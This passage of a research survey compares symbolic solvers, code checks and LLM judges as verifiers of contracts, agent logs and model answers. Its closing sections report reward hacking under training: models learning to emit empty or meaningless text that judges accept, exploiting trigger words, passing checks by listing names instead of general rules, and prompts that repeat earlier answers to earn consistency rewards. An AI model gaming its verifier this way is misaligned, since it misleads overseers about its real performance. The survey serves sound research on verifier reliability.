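Wang and colleagues replaced the original labels, which reflected how people would ordinarily interpret a contract, with labels based on strict logic. Under the new labels, anything that depends on an unstated assumption is neutral. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral, including 18 that had been contradictions.

For example, one clause limits the use of confidential information to the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the statement limits the use of that information to the purposes stated in the agreement. Under the strict definition the pair is neutral, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure, though many readers would say the clause supports the statement.

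The new labels favour the solver, which also returns "neutral" whenever the formulas lack a needed assumption. Against the original labels, it would probably have missed more contradictions and entailments. The comparison was still fair to the plain prompt, which contained the same guidelines the annotators used. The models applied these guidelines too loosely. Llama-3.1-8B labelled neutral pairs as entailments in 30.4 percent of the sample, and Claude did so in 20.3 percent.

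Even the strict labels rely on unstated rules. In one pair labelled as a contradiction, the clause requires the recipient to return all tangible information and confirm the destruction of electronic copies, and the statement allows the recipient to keep some information afterwards. A solver finds a conflict only if the formulas include the background rule that nobody may keep what they must return or destroy. The translation prompt asked models to write such rules, but the models also added rules that the contract didn't support, such as ones about which obligations continue after it ends.

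People also find the boundary hard to draw. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.627, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A logician settled their disagreements, most of which were about whether a clause supported a statement or was merely compatible with it.

The right reading depends on the checker's purpose. A strict checker suits someone who needs every reported contradiction to be beyond dispute. An editor or a customer-service manager probably also wants to know about statements that no reasonable reader would accept together, even if some unusual circumstance could reconcile them.

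### Verdicts that only look like a solver's

Wang and colleagues also gave each model the formulas it had written and asked what label a solver would return. GPT-OSS-120B answered "entailment" or "contradiction" where Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas in 15.3 percent of cases. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 52.5 percent of cases, or 28.6 percent when cases with invalid code were excluded. They call this "scope laundering" because an informal judgement appears to be the result of a formal proof.

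These verdicts were nevertheless more accurate than Z3's for all five models. Claude's were 83.0 percent accurate, compared with 74.5 percent for Z3. This is probably because a model can fill gaps in the formulas from its knowledge of what contracts usually mean, which a solver can't do. Models made the opposite mistake, overlooking a constraint that allowed Z3 to reach a correct verdict, much less often (0.7 to 4.4 percent).

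Most of the drop in false contradictions also came before any solver ran. Claude's rate fell from 10.5 percent with the plain prompt to 2.0 percent when it judged from formulas, then to 0.7 percent with Z3. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 7.8, 0.4 and 0 percent. As with the AWS judge that read rules instead of a policy, much of the caution seems to come from putting the text into logical form.

Anyone who needs a solver's guarantee should have a program run the solver and save its output, rather than rely on a model's report that the formulas conflict.

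### What happens when the solver can't decide

In both experiments, the solver rarely reached a definite verdict but was usually right when it did. In the AWS experiment, that verdict is that an answer is valid, so good answers go unapproved when the solver is undecided. The verdict in the contract study can also be that two texts conflict, so undecided cases include missed contradictions. The same solver can therefore produce many false alarms or very few, depending on whether the user treats an undecided case as a fault.

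The same trade-off appears in mathematics, where an LLM judge found more faults than evidence from a proof checker did, but a larger share of its flags were wrong. *ProofPatch* (2026) compared the two at finding formal statements that misrepresent the ordinary-language mathematics they are supposed to express. On 143 graduate-level statements, the proof-checker evidence flagged 8 and was right about 7, while the judge flagged 78 and was right about 40.

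Rule-based checkers can also be less cautious than learned ones. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with an LLM judge on claims about molecular formulas. The checker had 92 percent recall and 51 percent precision, while the judge had 71 percent recall and 86 percent precision. The errors were factual errors rather than contradictions, and the checker could consult external reference values, so it did not need to prove a conflict before flagging a claim.

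Rules can also do better on both measures when the text has a fixed structure. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) altered structured records of a model's reasoning about security flaws in code. On three kinds of check, a mainly rule-based system found every alteration and raised no false alarms. Across all the mainly rule-based checks, a GPT-4.1 judge found 10 to 75 percent of the alterations, with a false-alarm rate of up to 16 percent. The alterations were artificial, and each targeted a particular check, which favors rules written for that check. But the records' structure also removes most of the translation that caused trouble with policies and contracts.

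An LLM judge does better than symbolic rules on errors the rules don't cover. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026), language models answered questions from a database of linked facts, and an LLM judge found more of the wrong answers than did rules about which kinds of things can be related. This was true both for rules written by people and for rules a program derived from the data. On queries with artificial faults, the judge caught nearly every fault, but it also flagged 30 to 38 percent of the faulty queries that still produced a correct answer.

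### No direct comparison on event order

No published experiment appears to compare how well symbolic and learned checkers find impossible orders of events in the same free-text answers. The closest studies each lack part of this comparison. Sakhawat and colleagues applied a cycle test to tables of event relations, without a learned verifier. Li and colleagues used an LLM judge to find timeline errors in stories, without a symbolic verifier. Salla and colleagues included 100 case files about time, but compared their solver with other ways of prompting the model, not with other ways of detecting contradictions. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tests LLM judges on the order of events, but in step-by-step traces instead of prose.

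*Time as Structure* (2026) asks a model six fairly ordinary questions about the dates in a legal claim, including when the claimant presented it, what the deadline was, how many days late it was and whether it was in time. The answers must follow simple rules, such as that the number of days late equals the presentation date minus the deadline. GPT-5.4's answers broke at least one rule in four of seven cases when it answered the questions separately, and in none when it answered them together. Only a program checked the rules, so the study can't show whether a learned verifier would have found conflicts in the same four cases.

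The policy and contract results suggest that a solver checking event order would raise fewer false alarms than a judge but miss more real contradictions. This may not hold, because a contract item contains only one clause and one statement, while a contradictory timeline may be spread over many sentences. Longer chains are harder for both the translator and the judge, and nobody has measured which loses accuracy faster.

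## Comparisons on records of what an agent did

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as programs that look up a bill or take a payment. The software running the agent logs what the agent does. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) represents each step as the tool's name, the arguments the agent gave it, the result it returned, and the step's position in the sequence.

A log of this kind avoids most of the translation that caused errors with prose. A paragraph may refer to one event in two different ways, but a tool has the same name throughout the log. The log also records the order of events, so a program only has to compare that order with a rule, whereas the cycle test has to search for an order that fits every statement. If the recorded order breaks the rule, the log contradicts any claim that the agent followed it.

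### A rule as code

Suppose an electricity company requires its phone agent to quote the price of a payment plan, wait for the customer to respond, and only then create the plan. This Python function returns the step number of every plan that breaks the rule:

```python
def faulty_plans(log):
    months = None      # length of the plan last quoted
    replied = False    # has the customer spoken since?
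    faults = []
    for event in log:
        if event.name == "quote_payment_arrangement":
            months, replied = event.args["months"], False
        elif event.name == "customer_turn":
            replied = True
        elif (event.name == "create_payment_arrangement"
              and event.succeeded):
            if event.args["months"] != months or not replied:
                faults.append(event.step)
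            months = None
    return faults
```

Suppose an agent requests a quote for a 12-month plan at step 14 of a log. The function stores the number 12 and sets "replied" to false. When the customer speaks at step 15, the function sets "replied" to true, so the 12-month plan the agent creates at step 16 passes. The function would report the plan if the agent created it before the customer spoke, because "replied" would still be false. It would also report a 24-month plan created after a 12-month quote. The function goes through the log only once, however far apart the events are.

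The function can't tell whether the agent read the price aloud or whether the customer agreed, since a customer who answers "no" has still taken a turn. These questions depend on what people said, so answering them raises the problem of translation again. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) divided their rules similarly. They wrote 16 of a flight-booking agent's 20 policies as code, but during training they used an LLM judge for the other four, one of which required the user's explicit confirmation before a change.

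Some rules can't be fully checked until the agent has finished. A program can detect a plan without a quote as soon as the agent creates the plan, but it can't confirm that the agent never closed a file until the run ends.

### Code and language models on the same phone calls

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compared symbolic and learned verifiers on records of what an agent did. Its benchmark, VAmoS Energy, consists of 100 simulated calls about utility bills. Each caller makes two to four requests, and the agent has 16 tools. On 97 completed calls from a calibration run, a program and two language models judged the same 744 checks using the same evidence. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with the program on 99.1 percent of the checks and GPT-5.6-luna on 98.9 percent.

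| Check | Evidence | Number of checks | Terra disagreed with code | Luna disagreed with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right account changes, in order | Tool results | 97 | 1 | 1 |
| No account tool before the identity check | Tool calls | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Required tool called | Tool calls | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden tool not called | Tool calls | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Quote, customer turn, then create | Tool calls and turns | 34 | 2 | 1 |
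| No secret spoken before the identity check | Speech | 97 | 2 | 2 |
| Figure stated on the right topic | Speech | 224 | 1 | 3 |
| One of a set of phrases used | Speech | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| One of several figures stated | Speech | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Figure repeated from a tool result | Speech and tool results | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the language model was right in 7 and the program in 8. All the program's errors came from parsing speech. For example, it took a spoken postal code for a quantity and confused the number of payments with the number of months. The language models missed a setting that the agent had turned off and on again, overlooked a clause, and gave verdicts that conflicted with the evidence they had quoted.

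Since the program erred only on speech, the language models must have been wrong in all five disagreements about tool calls and their order, three of which concerned the rule about quoting before creating a plan. In the ten disagreements about speech, the program was wrong seven times and the language models three times. These numbers are small, and a check counts twice if both models disagreed with the program on it.

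The agreement rate does not measure accuracy, because the review would not have found errors that the program and the models shared. It also depends on how precise the language model's instructions are. Here each check specified the value, the tolerance and the part of the conversation to examine. A call passed only if it passed every check, and each model agreed with the program's result on 85 of the 88 calls that the program could score completely. A judge given the requirements as ordinary prose agreed on 76. Meyer and colleagues changed both the instructions and the presentation of the evidence, so we can't tell which change caused the difference.

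In the main run of 4,200 calls, the simulated customers considered their goal met in 2,072, but 1,122 of those failed verification. A customer who is told that a payment went through can't see whether the tool recorded the right amount, but a verifier with access to the log can compare the agent's statement with the tool's result.

### Errors and gaps in the log

Errors in a log can lead to wrong verdicts. Meyer and colleagues audited 228 calls from the main run, where a language model gave the verdicts, and found 44 that were wrongly failed and one that was wrongly passed. In 17 cases the cause was an outdated interruption marker in the log. In others, tool results were missing or had timestamps earlier than the calls that produced them. The auditors had looked for suspicious cases, so 45 in 228 isn't an estimate of the error rate. They found no wrong verdicts in a separate group of 72 calls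 within the 228, half of them passes and half failures.

If a faulty timestamp places the result of creating a plan before the customer's response, a program that sorts events by time will report a violation that never happened. The auditors used the billing system's own records to distinguish errors in the log from errors in the agent's actions.

Other logs leave out events that a rule needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied a formal monitor to recorded runs from three existing datasets, which rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. The monitor could therefore check a rule such as "get approval before transferring money" only by flagging risky kinds of action, whether or not somebody had approved them. The researchers attribute the resulting false alarms to the data, since the monitor's logic can express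 the full rule.

### Application state and screenshots

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that hard-coded checks matched human verdicts much more often than an LLM judge did. The agents tested carry out tasks in desktop programs such as spreadsheets and browsers. Across 120 completed runs, the hard-coded checks matched the human verdict on 113, while the LLM judge matched it on 95. On individual items in the tasks' checklists, the checks agreed with people 97.3 percent of the time and the judge 92.2 percent. The gap is wider for whole tasks because one misjudged item can reverse the verdict.

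However, the two verifiers had different evidence. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps that seemed relevant, and examined screenshots from those steps. The code read the application's state directly, including saved files and settings. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screen can look almost right, but the cell's contents show the error. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using code from the effect of seeing the application's state. A judge with access to the same state might have scored much higher.

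The researchers had also repaired the code before this comparison. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with those of an LLM evaluator. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the checking code was at fault in 76 of them. An automatic procedure fixed 68 of these. Before the repairs, the code's verdicts matched people's on about 102 of the 120 test runs (85.2 percent), about 7 more than the judge's did. After the repairs, the lead was about 18 runs.

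The choice of tasks also helped the code. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because code couldn't fully check them. In a drawing program, for instance, code can confirm that an arrow and two boxes exist, but it may not tell whether the arrow visibly connects them.

### The same requirements for both verifiers

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a symbolic verifier with a learned one on handoffs between agents. In its tasks, one agent reads a user's request, extracts the mandatory requirements, and for each one copies the sentence that states it and writes a formula. Other agents then choose the settings. A program evaluates the formulas on the final decision, and an LLM checker receives the same list of requirements and the same decision. The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small model, for both the agents and the checker.

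The program flagged 78.7 percent of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, and the LLM checker flagged 59.0 percent. The program's false-alarm rate on the 28 decisions that met every requirement was 42.9 percentage points lower than the LLM checker's. The paper doesn't give the two rates, but the difference means the LLM checker flagged at least 12 of the 28. Tests with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b showed no clear gap in detection, though these tests produced only 4 and 11 violating decisions, respectively.

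The program evaluates formulas exactly, so the violations it missed came from errors in the extracted list of requirements. When the researchers supplied the correct requirements, it missed none. In runs with Qwen3-8B, the extracting model had turned a preference into a requirement in 54 of the 139 items that passed the automatic filters.

One request requires a security review whenever someone gets administrator rights, but it also states preferences for granting the rights and for having no review. If the model lists both preferences as mandatory, no decision can satisfy the list, and the program will reject even a good decision. A solver could detect this conflict before any agent made a decision, but it wouldn't detect an extra requirement that was consistent with the others.

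*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) starts with explicit rules, which removes extraction from the comparison. It uses 832 synthetic sets of clinical rules, such as rules for keeping a patient's unmet need on record until someone resolves it. Some sets describe sequences of events across several appointments, though none are agent logs. In 612 sets, some input or sequence of events violates a stated safety property. The solver Z3 found all 612 with no false alarms, taking about 3 milliseconds per set. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, was also correct on every set but took 5.9 seconds for each. Qwen3-8B found 602 and raised 11 false alarms on the 220 safe sets. All its errors were on deliberately difficult examples.

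The solver's score is unsurprising because the rules have finitely many possible inputs, though during the evaluation the researchers had to fix a bug that reported a timeout as proof of safety. GPT-5.5's score is more informative because it suggests that a strong judge can match a solver when the rules are explicit and fairly short. The judge also gave a working counterexample for each violation, which a program can confirm by running the rules. A program can't check the judge's "safe" verdicts the same way, whereas the solver's "safe" verdicts cover every possible input within the limits of its encoding.

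Longer records may be harder for a judge to assess. In controlled tests, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* found that language models became less accurate at reasoning about event order as the events moved further apart and the number of rules grew.

### Rules that are too strict or incomplete

Code that checks an agent's log directly can still give the wrong verdict if the programmer encoded the wrong requirement. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 agent runs from four benchmarks. They found that the official verdict was wrong for 9.8 and 20.0 percent of runs on the two benchmarks scored mainly by code, and for 13.5 and 30.5 percent on the two scored by language models. These figures show that code can be wrong quite often, but they don't show which kind of verifier is better, because the tasks differed.

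In one run, a user asked an agent to cancel some flight bookings and give the total cost of the remaining ones. The agent correctly answered $708. The checker failed the run because it searched the answer for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another run, a user wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the user to a human without making the returns. The checker passed this run because its criterion was an unchanged database.

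A program's mistakes are at least consistent, which makes them easier to find. LiveMCPBench, one of the benchmarks scored by a language model, writes new criteria for each task every time it runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran it 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. Some of this variation came from the agent, which performed the tasks afresh each time.

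Tests on web agents also found that rules rejected many successful runs. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected expert verdicts on more than 1,300 runs. According to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), the rule-based checks approved only 55.9 percent of the successful ones, and 83.8 percent of the runs they approved were successful. An LLM judge using o4-mini also rejected many successful runs. On WebArena tasks, it approved 58.0 percent of them and the rules approved 53.8 percent, but on WorkArena tasks, it approved 54.1 percent and the rules approved 91.9 percent.

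Error rates depend on how carefully people write and revise the checks. In *MultiVerse* (2026), code wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1 percent of attempts before the researchers corrected it. They found the faults by examining cases where the code disagreed with an LLM that judged the same database changes. The LLM's majority verdict from three votes matched human reviewers on 97.5 percent of checks.

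Disagreements can also reveal rules that nobody encoded. *NOMOS* (2026) compares an LLM judge with code derived from written policies. The judge was wrong about structural clauses in 30 of 77 disagreements. But it flagged 14 database changes for which the code had no rules, including a changed destination and a price that the agent had failed to recalculate.

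## What happens when a model is trained against its verifier

Almost all the tests so far used text from models that had not been trained to satisfy the verifier. Developers also use verifiers in reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs are scored and the model becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. When the score comes from a verifier, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it just as it would a right one.

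Most of the evidence concerns mathematical answers, with some from code and logic puzzles. No published study appears to train a model against a solver that searches the model's prose for contradictions. The mechanism should carry over, since the training algorithm receives only a number whatever the verifier checks, but the typical errors may differ. A mathematical checker compares an answer with an answer key, so it rejects an answer that omits the result. A contradiction checker usually has no key and accepts any answer in which it finds no conflict, even an empty one.

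If a model is rewarded when the verifier finds no contradiction, a missed contradiction means an inconsistent output is rewarded, while a false alarm means a consistent output is not. When a solver misses many contradictions but rarely raises false alarms, as in the contract experiment, most of its errors are therefore the kind that training can reinforce.

### How rare errors become common

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

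1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the verifier accepts one answer out of eight. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If the accepted answer is wrong, training strongly reinforces the error. This is most likely to happen on hard questions, where honest attempts rarely succeed. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

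Suppose a model uses a trick in one answer out of a thousand, and the verifier accepts every answer that uses it but only half of the honest attempts. The trick would hardly affect the verifier's measured accuracy on a fixed benchmark. In training, however, answers that use the trick get a higher average reward than honest attempts, so the model uses it more often. If the odds of the trick doubled with every round of updates, it would appear in about half of all answers after ten rounds.

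The reward can rise while the answers get worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record can be insufficient to determine what fraction of answers are correct. The record contains the verifier's verdicts but no independent evidence of whether they were right, so someone has to check a sample of answers by other means.

### Rules and judges in mathematical training

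In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based and learned verifiers, first on a fixed set of answers and then in training. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematical datasets and had GPT-4o label each against the answer key. On a sample of 1,000 answers, including some to science questions, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human labels (kappa = 0.93).

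When the rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99 percent of the time, but on average they recognised only 86 percent of correct answers. They often rejected answers that were equivalent to the key but written differently, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". They also recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers can take more forms. On a set of general science questions, they recognised less than 60 percent of correct answers.

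Learned verifiers recovered some of these rejected answers. For training, the researchers checked each answer with rules first and sent only the rejected ones to a small language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several of these combined verifiers and regularly had GPT-4o score 1,000 fresh answers to estimate the true score, which they compared with the training reward.

| Verifier used in training | Correct answers recovered from those the rules rejected | Best average benchmark score | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's score |
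|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | none | 55.0 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then a 1.5B judge | 49% | 57.3 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then the same judge after fine-tuning | 62% | 55.6 | Diverged after about 450 steps |

Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on fixed answers but worse as a source of reward. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped. GPT-4o's score later fell steeply, and performance eventually collapsed. The model trained against the judge had learned to submit nearly empty answers or long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted as correct.

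Huang and colleagues then tested a range of learned verifiers on 13 kinds of trivial or manipulative answer. Some judges that write out their reasoning accepted certain kinds often, in one case 77.9 percent of the time. Two versions of xVerify, a verifier that outputs its verdict directly, accepted at most about 1 percent of answers in any main category. In a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and training did not collapse late in the run.

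The researchers suggest that an answer can steer the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict, whereas a classifier writes no reasoning. This is plausible, but the direct-verdict models all came from one family and had their own training data, so the output format may not be the only cause. The untuned 1.5B judge also accepted many trivial answers in the probes, yet the model being trained didn't exploit this, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough to discover the flaw.

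An NLI classifier also gives a direct verdict, so it might resist this kind of manipulation better than a judge that reasons in writing. But nobody in this study trained a model against one, and resisting meaningless text wouldn't make up for NLI classifiers' poor precision on legal documents.

### How much error rates vary

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. The rates they collected vary widely even among learned verifiers:

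| Verifier and material | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, same mathematics benchmark | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model, on answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak judge applying medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge applying science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

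The materials differ, so the table can't rank the verifiers, but it does show that learned verifiers don't always lean towards acceptance. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it. Rules that match answers to a key mostly reject too much, while rules that test a substitute for the real goal can accept too much. A contradiction checker tests such a substitute if the real goal is a correct answer.

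Trivial inputs raise the rate of wrong acceptances further. In one set of the survey's tests, the average rate was 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for o1. Huang and colleagues report only 1.2 percent for Qwen2.5-72B with their own inputs, so the rate depends heavily on the inputs and probably on the judge's instructions. Current judges may be harder to fool than these older models.

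Judges can also become less reliable as the answering model improves. The survey describes a verifier that worked without an answer key, as contradiction judges normally do. It rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. The test involved no training, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy measured before training may not hold afterward.

### Why random errors do less harm

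Other experiments found that training can tolerate many wrong verdicts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, that training is robust to verifier errors and that it amplifies them. Distinguishing random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger resolves much of the disagreement.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 20 percent of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 20 percent of correct ones, choosing them at random. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one 0.2. In general, the difference is

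J = 1 − (wrong-acceptance rate) − (wrong-rejection rate),

which is 0.6 here. A model that improves from 30 to 40 percent correct sees its average reward rise from 0.38 to 0.44, a gain of 0.06 instead of 0.10. The signal is weaker but still favours correct answers, and no choice of wording can earn more. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and if it is negative, they favour wrong answers.

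In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems using unit test results, but sometimes inverted the results for the whole group of answers to a question. Inverting up to 20 percent of these groups left the final score within 1 point of the 89.0 percent reached with accurate results. The loss was about 2 points at 30 percent and substantial from 40 percent. The evidence for a 1-point limit is weak because the evaluation used only 90 problems, and the 95 percent confidence interval at 20 percent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

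How errors were added also mattered. Inverting the verdicts for a whole group of answers reverses every advantage in it, so if this happens 20 percent of the time, the average update is still in the right direction, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal strength. Inverting the verdicts for single answers can place a wrong answer above the right ones in its group. Doing this to 10 percent of answers lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4 percent, though only two runs support that figure.

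Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score with a 30B judge was 87.1 percent. With a 4B judge, the true score peaked at 70.4 percent and fell to 65.2 percent, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one was less precise. Each result comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't identify how the model exploited the 4B judge, if it did.

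### Errors that a model can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested exploitable errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly slowed learning. So did wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrong acceptances did more damage:

- When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the models soon learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer, and progress stalled.
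- When it accepted any answer with a certain opening word, the model adopted the word but kept most of its reasoning. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with the accurate checker.
- When the trigger was a word associated with programming, the model began to write imitation code followed by invented results. Accuracy collapsed to 0.6 percent.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted errors on only one side of the correct value could cause a collapse, while one that made more mistakes by accepting errors on both sides led only to a plateau. The models also didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues used small models and one arithmetic task, so the percentages won't apply to prose.

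A contradiction checker's errors probably resemble the planted errors more than random noise. If a translator can't convert "around that time" into a date, it will fail whenever the phrase appears, and a model could earn more reward by writing vaguely. If a judge tends to miss conflicts between distant paragraphs, a contradiction is more likely to pass when the conflicting statements are far apart.

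Systematic false alarms could also do more harm in prose than in arithmetic. A model can avoid one number format without losing information. But a translator that drops "says" can make two people's conflicting claims look like a contradiction, so a model trained against it may stop mentioning that people disagree.

### A correct checker with an incomplete rule

A symbolic checker can apply its test perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explained their directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested whether the proposed rule covered every eastbound train and no westbound one, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a general rule.

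GPT-5-mini used the shortcut in no cases at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, 458 of the 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never used the shortcut. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of training. The researchers also trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. For the copy trained with the original checker, a gap between the reward and performance under a stricter test opened partway through training and kept growing.

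The stricter test changes the names of the trains but keeps their properties, so a rule about red cars still passes, while a list of the old names fails. Training with this test kept the gap near zero.

The cycle test has a similar weakness when used as a reward. A model could always pass by stating no orderings, or by claiming that events happened in the order the question mentions them. Both answers are consistent, so passing them would not be a bug in the test. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a verifier with deliberately bad outputs before training starts. For a contradiction checker, these could include an empty answer, a vague one and a complete but invented timeline.

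### Saying less and answering "unknown"

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models using a language model, Qwen3-32B, as the verifier. It compares the whole answer with retrieved web documents about the question, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The results only partly apply to self-contradiction because the verifier checks answers against outside documents, but an answer can satisfy either check by making fewer claims.

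After training, the average number of claims Qwen3-8B made in short biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On average, each biography lost about 16 wrong or unsupported claims and 0.2 correct ones, which is better for most readers.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know" 55.2 percent of the time. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. The published rates imply that correct answers fell from about 20 to 18 percent of all questions while wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent, so the model mostly withheld answers it would have got wrong.

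These results depended on limits to how far training could change the model. GRPO can include a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak in a separate comparison, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers. In the main experiments, they also stopped training if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10 percent. Replacing the single verdict with the share of claims that weren't contradicted led the model to add true statements that had little to do with the question.

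The reward based on retrieved documents favored withholding false claims in particular. A reward for self-consistency alone would score true and false claims the same as long as neither conflicted with the rest of the output, so there is less reason to expect it to make a model selective in the same way.

A reward can discourage a model from withholding answers unnecessarily if the developer knows which questions have answers. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trains models on questions about time and rewards "No Answer" only when the question can't be answered. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) scores a model's ordering of events by the share of pairs in the correct order, and counts every pair with a missing event as wrong. Four events make six pairs, so a model that leaves out one event and orders the others correctly gets three pairs right and earns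 half the reward. An order that the scoring program can't read earns nothing.

### Being consistently wrong

A model's claims can also be consistent with each other but false. *Time-R1* (Liu, Han et al., 2025) guarded against this when training a model to date three news events and put them in order. The reward penalises an order that conflicts with the model's own dates, but a model could avoid most such conflicts by giving all three events the same date. The reward therefore also penalises trivial answers of this kind and scores the dates and the order against the true ones.

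When the correct answers aren't known, some developers reward agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers each question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one is rewarded. This can work at first even when the most common answer is often wrong. In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, the most common answer was correct for only 37 percent of questions at the start, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. This is possible because wrong answers that differ from the most common one still get no reward. For example, if the correct answer is 7 and the most common answer is 5, an answer of 9 correctly gets zero. This training raised one model's score on a small set of competition problems from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

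Longer training on larger sets usually went wrong. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains such collapses mathematically and cites earlier findings that rewards of this kind push a model towards its initial majority answer. The model's answers then agree more often, whether or not they are right.

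Agreement with an earlier answer is even easier to achieve. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a program revised a model's instructions to increase a reward for consistency. One resulting prompt instructed the model to repeat its previous answer and ignore requests to reconsider. This prompt earned a reward of 0.86 but a true score of only 0.40. The researchers had encouraged the program to look for loopholes in this run, and they changed the prompt instead of training the model. The result therefore shows that the loophole exists, but not how often a model would learn to exploit it in training.

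Learned consistency checkers have their own weaknesses as rewards. *CLARity* (2025) trained models with a judge that checked whether their reasoning was consistent. Very small judges missed inconsistencies, while somewhat larger ones detected them but could accept a plausible shortcut as real reasoning. To address this, *CLARity* first trained the model to discuss each answer option explicitly, which made its reasoning easier to check, and then rewarded consistency without requiring that format. In *KnowRL* (2025), models that wrote their own tasks increased agreement by making the tasks too simple or too complex, and the researchers had to filter these tasks out.

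Consistency training does not always end this way. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-4-31B as a judge. Before training, the model often judged that a response broke a rule when it checked that rule separately, but accepted the same response when it checked the full list of 57 rules. Training reduced the share of inconsistent cases from 70.9 to 37.5 percent.

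The judge could have become more consistent by changing its verdicts on single rules or by giving the same overall verdict every time. To prevent changes to the single-rule verdicts, the researchers took the training target from a frozen copy of the original judge and penalised departures from its behaviour. After training, only 3.7 percent of the single-rule verdicts had changed, compared with 36.4 percent of the overall verdicts, and the judge still used all three possible verdicts ("yes", "no" and "unsure").

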